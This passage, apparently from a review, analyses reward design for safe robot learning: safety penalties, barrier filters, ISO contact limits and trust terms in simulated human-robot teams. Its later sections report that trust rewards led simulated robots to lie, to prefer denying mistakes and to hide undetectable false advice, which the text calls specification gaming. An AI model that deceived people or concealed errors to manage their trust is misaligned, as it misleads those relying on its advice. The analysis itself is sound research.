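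Ray, Achiam and Amodei write in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that a safety-term weight suited to the finished policy does nothing to keep the robot within safety requirements while it learns. They also expect cost functions to carry over between jobs better than reward functions do, since a rule against hitting people applies whatever the robot is building. They acknowledge the criticism that someone still has to write the cost function, and that a mistake in it could make the robot unsafe.

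The robots were a sliding point, a two-wheeled car and a quadruped, which had to reach goals, press buttons or push boxes among hazards. Each unsafe step counted as one violation, and the limit was 25 violations per 1,000-step episode. The researchers covered 18 tasks with three training runs each, and compared every algorithm with PPO, a standard learning method that received no information about violations.

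Adding a Lagrangian penalty to PPO cut the cost above the limit to 2.6 per cent of PPO's, but it cut the task reward to 24 per cent. The quadruped fared worst, with 2.1 per cent of PPO's excess cost and a task reward of 0.0. PPO alone had taught the same robot to walk, so the penalty had in effect stopped it moving. Constrained policy optimisation, which recalculates the penalty at each update, kept 78 per cent of the reward and 59 per cent of the excess cost. The limit allowed one unsafe step in forty, which is lenient for a robot that might work near people.

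*Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), a successor to Safety Gym, rates the Lagrangian method as dependable but limited. In simulations with a speed limit, adding the method reduced one four-legged walker's safety cost from 894 to 0 and its reward by 43 per cent. It reduced a swimmer's reward by 30 per cent, but its cost only fell from 102 to 60.

### Penalties against constraints on a walking robot

A carefully tuned fixed penalty can do better than these arguments suggest. Srisuchinnawong and Manoonpong (2025), in *Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need*, trained a simulated 60-kilogram quadruped to walk forwards without tilting more than 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees). They rewarded forward speed and penalised tilting sideways or lengthways. They searched for good settings for each method, then trained the robot at least ten times per method, for 500 episodes each time.

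With the tuned fixed penalty, the robot broke the tilt limit on three of 25,000 steps. With a Lagrangian-type method, it broke the limit about 2 per cent of the time and tilted by as much as 20 degrees. The researchers suggest that the Lagrangian method led to more violations because its weight can start near zero and need many updates to take effect, and the robot violates the limit in the meantime. A fixed weight has its full effect from the first step. Fixed penalties that rose steeply only near the limit did much worse than both, with estimated violation rates between 16 and 60 per cent.

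Two methods that recompute the weights directly also kept the robot upright. One, CRPO, trains on the penalty alone whenever the penalty exceeds a tolerance, and had no violations in 25,000 steps. The other, the researchers' own ROGER, sets the weights according to how close the robot's tilt is to its limit, and had one violation in 50,000 steps. If the sideways tilt is at half its limit and there is no other tilt, the penalty gets a weight of 0.5² = 0.25 and speed gets the remaining 0.75. At the limit, speed gets no weight. The robot reached 0.6 metres per second with ROGER, and about 0.3 with CRPO or the fixed penalty.

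The fixed penalty matched the best methods on safety in this experiment, but at half of ROGER's speed. Finding the right penalty weight took repeated training runs. This was little trouble in simulation, but on a physical robot this heavy, any badly chosen value could cause a fall.

Srisuchinnawong and Manoonpong tested only ROGER on a physical robot, so they compared penalties with constraints only in simulation. The robot, a quadruped, learned to walk from scratch in five trials of about an hour each. It had slack ropes to catch it but never fell, and it reached 0.3 metres per second after about 40 minutes. ROGER currently handles only quantities that a robot senses about its own body, such as tilt, and the theory behind it assumes that the best behaviour incurs no penalty. Upright walking fits that assumption well, but handing someone a tool fits it less well because it requires closeness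 and contact.

*Constraints as Rewards* (2025) replaces the hand-designed reward with constraints, including one on the robot's final pose and one against falling. The Lagrangian method sets all the weights. The weight against falling settled quickly because the robot learned early not to fall. The finished policy also worked on the real robot. The paper compares the method with manually designed rewards but does not claim that a manually designed reward could never work. Its evidence therefore supports constraints more as a way to avoid hand-tuning than as a way to make robots safer.

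Combining penalties with constraints can encourage a robot to break the constraints. Some methods enforce a constraint by treating each violation as a possible end to the episode. If the chance of ending is δ (delta), the algorithm multiplies the reward for that step by 1 − δ. *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026) explains the problem. Suppose a step earns 1 for the task and loses 3 for using too much power, a total of −2. If the robot also breaks a constraint and δ is 0.5, the total becomes −1, so the violation has halved the loss. Stepping into lava attracted the untrained agents in Khabibullaev and Dandekar's grid for a similar reason. The remedy is to replace the penalty with a bounded bonus for low power use. Every term is then zero or more, so a violation can no longer reduce a loss.

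### Filters and barrier terms

Weighted penalties and limits on expected harm both leave every action available, whereas a filter blocks some. To build one, a designer can write a function h that is positive while the robot is safe, zero at the edge of danger and negative beyond it. The clear gap between a robot and an obstacle is a simple example. The filter then requires

rate of change of h ≥ −α · h

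where α (alpha) is a positive constant. If the robot always has some command that satisfies this condition, h is a *control barrier function*.

For a stationary obstacle, the condition limits the robot's approach speed to α times the gap. If α is 1 per second, the robot may approach at up to 2 metres per second from 2 metres away, and at up to 0.5 metres per second from 0.5 metres away. If the policy commands 1.5 metres per second at 0.5 metres, the filter cuts the speed to 0.5 metres per second.

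The same function can supply a reward term. Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, use

r = min(rate of change of h + α · h, 0) + exp(−‖v_policy − v_safe‖² / σ²) − 1

where v_policy is the velocity that the policy commands and v_safe is the velocity after filtering. The first part measures how far the command falls short of the condition. The rest grows with the size of the filter's correction but never costs more than 1. In the example, the first part is −1.5 + 0.5 = −1. With σ (sigma) at 0.5 metres per second, the rest is about −0.98. Yang and colleagues multiply the sum by 100, so this command would lose about 198 points.

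A distance penalty such as Hao's applies whenever the robot is close to something, even if the robot is standing still, whereas a barrier term penalises the robot only for approaching too fast. This suits a robot that has to work near people, but it gives the robot no incentive to keep more distance than the barrier condition requires.

Yang and colleagues tested the filter and the reward term separately and together on a simulated point that had to cross a space full of obstacles. The table shows how often the point reached the goal without colliding in 1,000 random layouts.

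| Used in training | Filter on afterwards | Filter off afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | – | 51.4% |
| Barrier reward | – | 91.9% |
| Filter | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Both | 99.0% | 92.7% |

The ordinary reward already subtracted 1 point for a collision, but it added 20 for a single step at full speed towards the goal. This may help explain why a policy with no other safety training failed almost half the time.

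When the filter was turned off, a policy trained only with the filter did worse than one trained without it. The filter had corrected every dangerous command, so the policy had little chance to learn which commands were dangerous. With the filter off, training with both the filter and the barrier reward scored 92.7 per cent, against 91.9 per cent for the barrier reward alone, a difference small enough to be chance. When the researchers added random disturbances to the robot's motion, the gap widened to 91.7 against 87.6 per cent.

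They then trained a Unitree G1, a humanoid robot, with both parts and ran it without a filter. It steered around obstacles even when its commands directed it into them, and it climbed stairs with steps 30 centimetres high. A version trained without the barrier terms caught its feet on the same stairs and stumbled. This hardware test compares safety training with no safety training, so it cannot separate the effect of the reward from that of the filter.

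*FAITH* (2026), which also includes tests on a humanoid, keeps a learned filter running after training. Policies that had not trained with the filter earned less task reward because they had not adapted to its corrections, and they were slightly less safe. The two experiments suggest that a robot that will use a filter should train with it, and that a robot that will run without one needs a safety term in its reward as well.

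Filters also need a safe action to fall back on, and stopping is not always safe. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey, points out that an immediate stop can be dangerous when a robot is balancing or carrying a load. In *FAITH*, when a humanoid was pushed too hard, it stopped trying to balance and fell away from the forbidden area, protecting its head and hands.

### SLAC and safety before the task

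Hu, Stone and Martín-Martín (2025), in *SLAC*, apply the safety term before the robot has a task to learn. Their robot was a Tiago, a two-armed machine on wheels. In a crude simulator, it first built up a repertoire of short movements, earning reward for movements with varied and distinguishable effects. The researchers added the safety term

r_safe = −0.01 · ‖a‖² − 0.1 · ‖a − a_prev‖² − 0.2 · [collision] − 0.05 · [excessive force]

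Here, a is the current set of 17 command values and a_prev is the previous set. Each bracket equals 1 when the event inside it happens and 0 otherwise. The robot therefore loses reward for large commands, abrupt changes, collisions and excessive force.

With these weights, a change of command with a squared size of 2 incurs the same penalty as a collision, so the term discourages jerky motion at least as strongly as it discourages hitting things. The force penalty is the same however far the force exceeds the threshold, so it doesn't discourage a robot that is already pressing too hard from pressing harder.

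The real robot then learned four tasks by choosing from this repertoire: wiping a whiteboard, wiping it with an obstacle in the way, pushing rubbish into a tray and sweeping rubbish into a bag. Each movement lasted five seconds, so 50 minutes of practice involved only about 600 choices. The finished policies succeeded in 33 of 40 attempts, and the robot violated its safety constraints five times during training. A method that learned from scratch with raw commands never succeeded and had 45 violations. Another, which refined a policy from simulation on the real robot, succeeded nine times and had 130 violations.

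Hu and colleagues did not test their method without the safety term, so the low number of violations could come from that term, the limited repertoire or the slower pace of decisions. The rewards for the real jobs also penalised collisions and large forces. The results support the method as a whole but do not show how much the safety term contributed.

The repertoire works rather like a soft filter, because the robot can choose only movements that the safety term has already shaped. But it does not guarantee safety. Four of the five violations happened in the whiteboard job with the obstacle, and the simulator had no such obstacle.

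### Safety standards as reward terms

ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification from 2016, sets distance and contact limits for robots that share a workspace with people, so designers don't have to invent their own. The 2025 revision of ISO 10218-2 adopted the contact limits unchanged (Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli, 2026, *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*). Both the distance limits and the limits on contact force amount to caps on the robot's speed (*Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications*, 2025).

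The separation rule requires enough distance for the robot to stop before it reaches a person. That distance is

S_p = v_h · (T + v/a) + v · T + v²/(2a) + C

where v_h is the person's speed towards the robot, v is the robot's speed towards the person, T is the robot's reaction time, a is its braking deceleration and C is a margin for sensor error. The first term is there because the person keeps walking while the robot reacts and brakes. Suppose the person walks at 1 metre per second, the robot reacts in 0.2 seconds and brakes at 2 metres per second squared, and the margin is 10 centimetres. The robot may then move at 1.56 metres per second when the person is two metres away and at 0.78 when the person is one metre away. At 30 centimetres it must already be stationary.

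The force rule permits contact as long as it stays below a pain threshold. Zanella and colleagues derive the speed cap by treating the robot and the body part as two masses with a spring between them, which stands for the flesh. The spring stores F²/(2k) of energy when the force reaches F, where k is its stiffness. Setting this equal to the energy that the collision can put into the spring gives

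v_max = (F_max / √k) · √(1/m_R + 1/m_H)

where m_R and m_H are the effective masses of the robot and the body part. As an illustration, take a force limit of 300 newtons, a stiffness of 40,000 newtons per metre, a robot mass of 4 kilograms and a forearm mass of 2 kilograms. The cap is 1.3 metres per second. If the forearm is trapped against a table and can't recoil, the 1/m_H term disappears and the cap falls to 0.75. Zanella and colleagues recommend this stricter calculation for trapped limbs, a case that the specification's speed formula does not explicitly cover.

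One of the two sources for the pain thresholds is a study in which researchers pressed slowly on 29 body regions of 100 healthy adults. For impacts shorter than half a second, the specification allows at least twice as much force. According to the specification, its values may change as more data arrive, and designers should be wary of applying them to children or frail people. When the limit is a pressure, halving the contact area halves the permitted speed, so a speed limit calculated for a rounded gripper is too high when the gripper holds a screwdriver.

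Either cap can become a reward term that penalises the excess speed:

r_safety = −max(0, v − v_max)

Designers can also use the spare distance, S − S_p, where S is the current distance to the person, as the function h in a barrier term. The force term in *ContactRL* uses a threshold similarly, but acts only once the robot is touching someone.

A standard's caps apply at all times, but a reward term can only teach the robot to stay within them most of the time. A reward term therefore cannot replace a filter, though it can reduce how often the filter intervenes. A task reward is also needed because, as Zanella and colleagues observe, a robot can trivially avoid unsafe behaviour by staying switched off.

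Even hand-written filters can stop a robot more often than necessary. *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (2026) attributes unnecessary stops to the assumption that people walk at constant speed. Its controllers use the person's acceleration to predict the smallest gap during a worst-case stop. The researchers compared two versions with an industrial separation monitor, in simulation and on a real UR10e arm. One version adjusted the arm's speed as the person moved and kept the arm close to its planned path. The controllers do not learn, so the experiment compares ways of enforcing a limit but does not show how a reward penalty would have performed.

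### Harms outside the measurements

Five trials without a fall provide little evidence about rare accidents. A robot that falls in 45 per cent of trials would still complete five without a fall about one time in twenty. To show with the usual 95 per cent confidence that violations happen less than once in a million steps, researchers would need about three million steps without one. At SLAC's ten commands per second, that would take 83 hours of operation. The calculation holds only if conditions stay the same throughout.

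Statistical extrapolation can greatly underestimate how often a robot violates a safety limit. Srisuchinnawong and Manoonpong fitted a smooth curve to the tilt measurements for the fixed penalty and estimated the probability of a violation at 2 × 10⁻¹². The robot had violated the limit three times in 25,000 steps, about 60 million times the estimated rate.

Other harms are missing from the cost function because no sensor or rule covers them. *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (Tsai, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that moves a desk lamp whose cord has caught on the handle of a glass pitcher. The arm touches only the lamp, but the pitcher still falls off the table. A robot penalized for collisions, closeness to the pitcher and excessive force could lose no reward. The paper also cites 30 trials of a quadruped that worked out safety rules from camera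 images. The remaining failures came from misreading the scene or drawing a boundary in the wrong place, and none came from failing to enforce a correct boundary.

These safety costs also leave out people's feelings about the robot. The quadruped, the humanoid and the Tiago all learned among obstacles, and their costs counted tilts, collisions and forces. *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) treats human factors as a hidden safety concern alongside immediate hazards such as collisions. It adds that existing industrial robots typically follow predefined safety rules and cannot adapt to live data about the people around them. An arm that swings towards a seated worker and stops 30 centimetres from the worker's face could satisfy the separation rule throughout and have a safety cost of zero, even if the worker refused to sit there again.

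## Simulations with a modelled person

Whether a person will work with a robot again depends on trust, which a simulator can represent only with a formula, called a *trust model*. The simulator also needs a *behaviour rule*, which predicts what the person does at a given level of trust, such as how likely they are to follow the robot's advice. Researchers can then run thousands of encounters without human participants, but the results depend on the two formulas as much as on the reward function.

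### Three forms of trust term

An *event bonus* rewards the robot each time it does something that raises trust. Guo and colleagues used one in their 2021 simulations. A *level payment* rewards the robot at every step for the person's current trust in it. In *ToP-ToM*, Yu, Serhan and Cangelosi (2023) gave one to a robot that advises a card player. A *band penalty* reduces the reward when trust is too low or too high. In *When Robots Say No*, Kuzmenko and Shvai (2025) built one into a simulator in which a robot decides whether to obey risky commands.

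| Form | Amount added at each step | Behaviour it invites |
|---|---|---|
| Event bonus | λ if trust rises, otherwise 0 | Advice that is likely to look right afterwards |
| Level payment | θ · T | Prolonging the task and hiding mistakes |
| Band penalty | −w · max(0, l − T, T − h) | Lowering trust by any means when it is above the band |

Here T is trust on a scale from 0 to 1, l and h are the lower and upper edges of the band, and λ, θ and w are weights.

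Unlike a bonus proportional to each rise in trust, a flat event bonus does not reward a robot for losing trust and regaining it, because a failure earns nothing and the next success earns no more than it would have without the failure. The weakness is in how the simulated person decides what counts as a success.

Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2024), in *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, simulated a person who searches buildings and can send in an armoured robot first. Sending the robot takes 10 units of time, and a person who meets a threat without it loses 10 units of health. Suppose the person gives health a weight of 0.9 and time a weight of 0.1, and the chance of a threat is 30 per cent. The expected weighted loss is then 0.1 × 10 = 1 with the robot and 0.3 × 0.9 × 10 = 2.7 without it, so the sound advice is to send the robot. But the simulated person judges advice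 by its outcome, and counts this advice as a failure in the 70 per cent of cases where there is no threat.

Bhat and colleagues did not use a trust bonus in this simulation, but their example shows the effect one would have. Reckless advice succeeds 70 per cent of the time and sound advice 30 per cent, so a bonus of λ favours reckless advice by 0.4λ. If the person follows the advice, the average penalty is 1.7 higher for reckless advice than for sound advice. Any bonus above 4.25 would therefore teach the robot to send people in unprotected. Bhat and colleagues found that, even without a bonus, trust was generally very low when the person and the robot were both extremely cautious, because the robot's caution kept looking unnecessary.

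Rewarding a robot for the level of trust encourages delay, as described earlier. It also encourages whatever keeps trust high, and honesty may not be the best way to do that. *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025) estimates how trust changes after a delivery robot fails. High trust stayed high with probability 0.88 when the robot denied the mistake, and with probability 0.67 when it apologised and made a promise. Denial did not repair trust that was already low. A robot that was rewarded for the level of trust and used this model to plan one step ahead would therefore choose denial over an apology with the people who trusted it most.

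*Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) reports that the simulated scenario with an unreliable robot ended with the highest trust and the worst performance, while the most productive scenario had the lowest trust.

The band penalty is meant to prevent this kind of overtrust. When trust is above the band, the robot increases its reward by lowering it. Telling the person about its limits would be a good way to do this, but failing at an easy task would also work. If the simulator has no action for admitting limits, the robot can lower trust only by behaving worse or explaining less.

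### False advice in the search mission

In their 2021 simulations, Guo and colleagues used the search mission described earlier, with 15 sites and an event bonus. As before, the person follows the robot's advice with a probability equal to their trust, t. Guo and colleagues compared two rules for what the person does when not following the advice. Under the earlier rule, the person does the opposite. Under the other, the person ignores the robot and decides alone, using a danger report that is usually less accurate than the robot's scan.

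False advice can lead to the right choice more often than honest advice under the "does the opposite" rule, but not under the "ignores" rule. Suppose a person deciding alone would make the right choice with probability q. Under the "ignores" rule, honest advice leads to the right choice with probability t + (1 − t)q, and false advice with probability (1 − t)q. The difference is t, which is never negative. Under the "does the opposite" rule, the difference is 2t − 1, which is negative when trust is below 0.5, the range in which the robot lied in the one-round example.

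The policies that Guo and colleagues computed for the 15 sites follow this pattern. A robot that maximised task reward and assumed that people do the opposite lied at low trust, and even when trust was slightly above 0.5, in order to push it down. Someone who reliably does the opposite is as easy to steer as someone who reliably obeys, and since failures move trust twice as much as successes in this model, low trust is quicker to reach. A robot that assumed people would ignore it did not lie. (It valued their trust only because it assumed that its own scan was better. When the researchers had it plan as though the person's report were the accurate one, it preferred to be distrusted.)

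To discourage the lying, they added an event bonus that fades with the site number k:

λ(k) = 80 / (1 + e^(0.5k))

In the one-round example, where trust was 1/3, honesty earned more reward than lying only if its bonus exceeded about 14.6. The fading bonus is 30.2 at the first site, 21.5 at the second, 14.6 at the third and 9.5 at the fourth. If the person's trust is still that low at the fourth site, the robot again gets more reward by lying, leaving aside the effect on later sites.

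The table shows average results over 10,000 simulated missions for a robot that judges danger accurately. Scores are negative because each one is a sum of penalties, so a score nearer zero is better.

| Robot assumes person | Person actually | Bonus | Score, trust starts at 0.33 | Final trust | Score, trust starts at 0.67 | Final trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the opposite | Does the opposite | No | −768 | 0.22 | −798 | 0.60 |
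| Does the opposite | Does the opposite | Yes | −833 | 0.35 | −801 | 0.63 |
| Does the opposite | Ignores | No | −809 | 0.22 | −716 | 0.60 |
| Does the opposite | Ignores | Yes | −763 | 0.35 | −698 | 0.63 |
| Ignores | Does the opposite | No | −878 | 0.48 | −801 | 0.63 |
| Ignores | Does the opposite | Yes | −877 | 0.48 | −800 | 0.63 |
| Ignores | Ignores | No | −711 | 0.48 | −700 | 0.63 |
| Ignores | Ignores | Yes | −713 | 0.48 | −700 | 0.63 |

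When people really do the opposite and start out distrustful, the team scores 65 fewer points with the bonus, and trust ends at 0.35, barely above where it began. When they start out trusting, the team scores 3 fewer points with the bonus, which is close to the simulation's random error.

The accuracy of the advice can be calculated from final trust using the Beta model. When the modelled person started out distrustful, the robot was right at roughly 27 per cent of sites without the bonus and 53 per cent with it. The robot that did not lie was right at 75 per cent, so the bonus removed only part of the lying. Even honest advice can't do much better than 75 per cent here, because each site's chance of a threat is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the likelier outcome therefore happens three times in four on average. With gains of 10 and 20, trust in such a robot tends towards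 0.6, so people who started at 0.67 ended at 0.63 even when the robot was honest.

The rows in which the robot's assumption is wrong are more useful to a designer, who can't be sure how people will behave. If a distrustful person ignores the robot when it assumes otherwise, the bonus improves the score from −809 to −763, because the lies it prevents weren't helping. Correcting the assumption helps more, giving −711 even without the bonus. A robot that assumes people will ignore it scores −878 when they instead do the opposite of what it says, the lowest score in the table. Whether this trust term helps or hurts depends largely on what people do when they distrust a robot.

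### Whether people do the opposite

Guo and colleagues support the "does the opposite" rule with one reference, a 2011 study by MacDonald, Nail and Harper called *Do people use reverse psychology?* According to Gizmodo, about two-thirds of the 200 college students surveyed said they used the technique in daily life. This is evidence about how people try to influence others, whereas the rule is about how people respond to advice they distrust.

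*Proposal of a Double Diamond Model of Social Response* (Nail, Di Domenico and MacDonald, 2013) distinguishes reverse psychology from anticonformity. Reverse psychology is the influencer's tactic of arguing for the opposite of what they want. Anticonformity is deliberately doing the opposite of what someone suggests. People may do this because they feel that someone is threatening their freedom or because they dislike the person, and both motives differ from doubting an adviser's accuracy.

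Anticonformity was also very rare in the 1950s experiments in which Solomon Asch asked people to compare the lengths of lines after a group had given a wrong answer. Nail and colleagues note that only one of 984 responses moved away from the group's answer, and that it may have been a mistake. This suggests that doing the opposite is not most people's default, but it is weak evidence about a distrusted robot, because Asch's participants could see the lines for themselves and had no particular reason to resent the group.

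A better argument for the rule, which Guo and colleagues do not make, is that when there are only two options, anyone who believes an adviser is wrong more than half the time should reverse its advice. But a low trust score does not necessarily reflect that belief. Someone who thinks a robot is right 70 per cent of the time might still give it a trust of 0.3 because a mistake could hurt them, and reversing its advice would then be a bad idea.

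Later work by the same research group moved away from the behaviour rule. Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2022) still built it into a robot that advised 45 real people at 100 sites each, in *Clustering Trust Dynamics in a Human-Robot Sequential Decision-Making Task*. They also used an event bonus, whose weight is proportional to √(N − i) at site i of N and fades much more slowly than in the 2021 version. They evaluated their trust predictions but not the behaviour rule, and recommended that future studies consider other rules.

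In *Effect of Adapting to Human Preferences on Trust in Human-Robot Teaming*, Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2023) replaced the earlier model of the person. Their modelled person follows advice with probability t and otherwise compares the two options, usually picking the one with the higher expected reward. By the calculation above, honest advice always helps such a person. They conclude that the robot needs no trust term as long as it shares the person's priorities.

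In their 2024 simulation, Bhat and colleagues gave the robot and the person different weights for health and time. When a cautious person worked with a risk-taking robot, trust could end very low, especially when the chance of a threat was 70 per cent rather than 30. Trust stayed up across all the priorities they simulated when the robot inferred the person's priorities from their choices and adopted them. This method deals with a cause of the distrust, whereas adding a reward for trust would have left the robot pursuing goals that the person did not share.

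### False advice in a card game

The robot in *ToP-ToM* had no ready-made model of the person to plan with and learned from recorded games of a simplified version of Cheat. An opponent lays cards face down and states what they are, possibly falsely, and the robot's human partner decides whether to challenge. The robot secretly knows whether the opponent is cheating and advises the partner. Yu and colleagues simulated all the human players and recorded 8,000 games with random advice as training data.

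The partner's behaviour rule looks complicated in print but simplifies. With σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), the probability of a challenge is

σ(T − r) if the robot advises a challenge, and σ(1 − T − r) if it advises against one

where r is a number from 0 to 1 that depends on the cards played and held. When T is below 0.5, advising a challenge makes one less likely, so this is another version of "does the opposite". The rule also keeps every probability between 27 and 73 per cent. Even a partner with complete trust often disregards good advice, and the best accuracy in the results is roughly at that ceiling.

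Yu and colleagues compared random advice with three trained policies. The team reward subtracts 0.1 for each card that the partner gains and adds 0.1 for each card that the opponent gains. The second policy adds a level payment of T. The third, the ToP-ToM policy, adds

⌈0.5 − T⌉ · T

where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. Rounding up gives 1 when T is below 0.5 and 0 otherwise, so the term is active only when trust is low. Directly below the formula, Yu and colleagues write the reverse: that trust counts above 0.5 and not below it. Their discussion of the results agrees with the formula, and so do the results themselves, since at high trust this policy does nearly as well as the one trained on the team reward alone.

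In the table below, accuracy is how often the partner judged the opponent correctly. The last two columns count the times when trust was low and false advice led the partner to the choice the robot wanted.

| Policy | Accuracy, low trust | Accuracy, high trust | Accuracy overall | False advice, opponent cheating | False advice, opponent honest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random advice | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.61 | – | – |
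| Team reward only | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 3,484 | 454 |
| Level payment | 0.54 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 1,338 | 1,547 |
| ToP-ToM | 0.42 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 192 | 1,468 |

Overall, the ToP-ToM policy was hardly more accurate than random advice, and at low trust it was clearly worse. The reward formula may be part of the reason. The robot receives almost 0.5 per step for trust just below 0.5, but nothing once trust rises just above that point. Since a card is worth 0.1, a robot that wins its partner's trust loses the equivalent of almost five cards in every round that follows. The robot therefore receives the most reward when trust is just under 0.5, where the partner still distrusts it.

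The accuracy figures suggest that the ToP-ToM policy spent more time at low trust. If overall accuracy is the average across all decisions, the policy made about 30 per cent of its decisions when trust was low, compared with about 12 per cent under the level reward. A term equal to T − 0.5 when trust (T) is below 0.5, and zero above that, would be active in the same range without a sudden change in reward at the threshold.

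The last two columns show how the trust terms affected the robot's lying. If the opponent is cheating and the robot advises against a challenge, a distrustful partner challenges anyway, the cards are turned over, and the partner sees that the robot was wrong. If the opponent is honest and the robot advises a challenge, the distrustful partner lets the play stand. The cards stay face down, the lie goes unnoticed, and trust does not change, because in this model it changes only after a challenge.

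Under the ToP-ToM policy, the robot gave successful false advice 1,660 times, down from 3,938 under the team reward alone. But the share of these lies that the partner could not discover rose from 12 to 88 per cent, and their number more than tripled. Yu and colleagues consider this the best policy because the team keeps the benefit of the lie without losing trust. A designer who had added the trust term to make the robot honest would call the result specification gaming.

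### A target band for trust

Kuzmenko and Shvai's simulator, EED Gym (for "empathic ethical disobedience"), tests when a robot should refuse an order, such as one to lift a load beyond its rated capacity. The robot can comply, ask for clarification or propose an alternative. It can also refuse plainly, with a neutral explanation, with an empathic one or with a constructive suggestion. Its reward has ten parts.

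| Event or quantity | Effect on reward |
|---|---|
| Progress on the task | + w_task · progress |
| Safety violation | − w_safety |
| Blame | − w_blame · blame score |
| Trust outside the band | − w_trust · max(0, l − T, T − h) |
| Any refusal | − w_refuse |
| Explanation | + w_explain |
| Request for clarification | − w_clarify |
| Proposed alternative | + w_alt |
| Empathic or constructive refusal | + w_style |
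| Refusal of a command that is in fact risky | + w_just |

Kuzmenko and Shvai give safety the largest weight, followed by the task and then the social terms. They estimated the blame scores from people's ratings but did not use them in training. Their default lower and upper limits on trust are l = h = 0.1, which taken literally would penalise any trust value other than 0.1. Elsewhere they describe a band of 0.10 either side of 0.70, so they presumably penalised trust below 0.60 or above 0.80.

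The trained robots almost always missed that band. The table shows results for PPO, the standard learning method, and several variations of it, including ones that use the action masks and Lagrangian training described earlier. "Unsafe" is the percentage of risky commands that the robot obeyed with harmful results. The stress tests used unfamiliar kinds of people and altered conditions, such as noisier estimates of risk.

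| Robot | Unsafe, familiar conditions | Trust | Unsafe, stress tests | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.7% | 0.94 | 9.9% | 0.46 |
| PPO with memory | 1.9% | 0.97 | 11.4% | 0.56 |
| PPO with action mask | 1.3% | 0.99 | 8.3% | 0.58 |
| PPO with Lagrangian | 1.5% | 0.97 | 8.9% | 0.46 |
| PPO without trust penalty | 1.2% | 0.99 | 8.4% | 0.54 |

Removing the trust penalty, which Kuzmenko and Shvai describe as optional, changed little. Trust rose from 0.94 to 0.99 in familiar conditions, which took it further from the band, and from 0.46 to 0.54 in the stress tests, which brought it closer. Removing the options to clarify and to propose alternatives had a much larger effect. The rate of unsafe compliance rose from 1.7 to 5.0 per cent, and a combined score for refusing the right commands fell from 0.81 to 0.46.

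The penalty is so weak because of how the reward and the trust model combine. At each step, trust falls by a small fraction of its value, rises by a fixed amount for a safe outcome and another for an explanation, and drops by some amount for a violation. A robot that stays safe and explains its refusals therefore pushes trust towards the top of the scale. The penalty at full trust is only 0.2 · w_trust per step, while the robot earns separate bonuses for explaining, for refusing kindly and for refusing the right commands.

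A stronger penalty might have done harm, because these robots were probably not trusted too much. A robot that causes harm on fewer than 2 per cent of risky commands may well deserve a trust of 0.95. Kuzmenko and Shvai based the 0.70 target on people's trust ratings, not on any robot's reliability. They showed 54 people ten written scenarios, each with a risky request and one of three responses chosen at random, and averaged all the ratings. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average rating was 0.31 for unsafe compliance, 0.85 for empathic refusals and 0.87 for constructive refusals.

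None of these averages falls inside the band. The target mixes low ratings for bad behaviour with high ratings for good behaviour, in proportion to how often participants saw each. If participants had seen only refusals, the target would have been about 0.86. A robot that always gave the responses people trusted most would receive a penalty for overtrust.

Kuzmenko and Shvai also tested robots that followed fixed rules. The results show that the modelled person's trust can vary widely without a change in safety. One robot refused whenever the estimated risk passed a threshold. Another used a formula fitted to the participants' ratings to decide when to refuse and in what style. Both refused about 11 commands per episode and had unsafe rates of about 25 per cent. Average trust was 0.26 for the threshold rule and 0.52 for the fitted formula.

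### Trust states in Frozen Lake and Battleship

In *Optimising Human Trust in Robots*, Alzahrani and Ahmad (2025) also aimed for moderate trust. They divided the scale into distrust (up to 0.40), trust (0.40 to 0.70) and overtrust (above 0.70). Alzahrani's doctoral thesis, *Measuring Human's Trust in Robots in Real-time During Human-Robot Interaction* (2025), describes the method in full. In these simulations, the learner plays the person and learns when to follow a robot's advice on crossing a frozen lake with holes in the ice, or on where to fire in a game of Battleship.

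The learner earns 50 points for a correct move, 50 for returning to the trust state from either extreme, 20 for staying in that state, and 20 for following correct advice or ignoring incorrect advice. It loses 30 for a wrong move, 30 for leaving the trust state, 20 for being in either extreme state, and 20 for ignoring advice while distrustful. Leaving the trust state and coming back therefore earns less than staying. The round trip earns −30 − 20 + 50 = 0, or 20 if the return also counts as a step in the trust state, while staying for two steps earns 40.

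The difficulty is in how trust changes. After each interaction, trust moves part of the way towards an experience score

E = 1 − average of |P·C − C·R| − A

where P stands for performance, C for control, R for risk tolerance and A for aversion to ambiguity. Alzahrani drew all four at random between 0 and 1 for each interaction. As described, then, the learner's choices have no effect on its trust, and it gains or loses the points for trust states by luck.

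In Frozen Lake, the learner finished with a total reward of 370 and was in the trust state for 79 per cent of episodes and the overtrust state for 9 per cent. In Battleship, its total reward was 523, and the shares were 65 and 25 per cent. These shares are hard to reconcile with the formula. If the four numbers are independent and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, E averages 1 − 1/6 − 1/2 = 1/3, which would lower trust into the distrust range. Some other detail, such as resetting trust at the start of each episode, must have kept it higher.

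Alzahrani and Ahmad conclude that their method adjusted trust dynamically and improved performance. The rising rewards show that the learner got better at the games. But the thesis only compares the two games with each other. It doesn't compare reward functions with and without the trust terms, so it offers no evidence that those terms helped.

The boundaries between states have the same fault as the target in EED Gym. Alzahrani set them at the quartiles of trust scores from earlier experiments and counted the top quarter as overtrust, so a quarter of the people in those experiments would be classed as overtrusting the robot no matter how reliable it was.

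### What a simulated person can establish

One clear case in a simulation is enough to show that a reward permits a certain behaviour. The card game shows that a robot with a trust term in its reward can still lie, mainly where nobody will notice. This is a risk with any person whose trust changes only when they find out that the robot was wrong, which is true of everyone to some extent.

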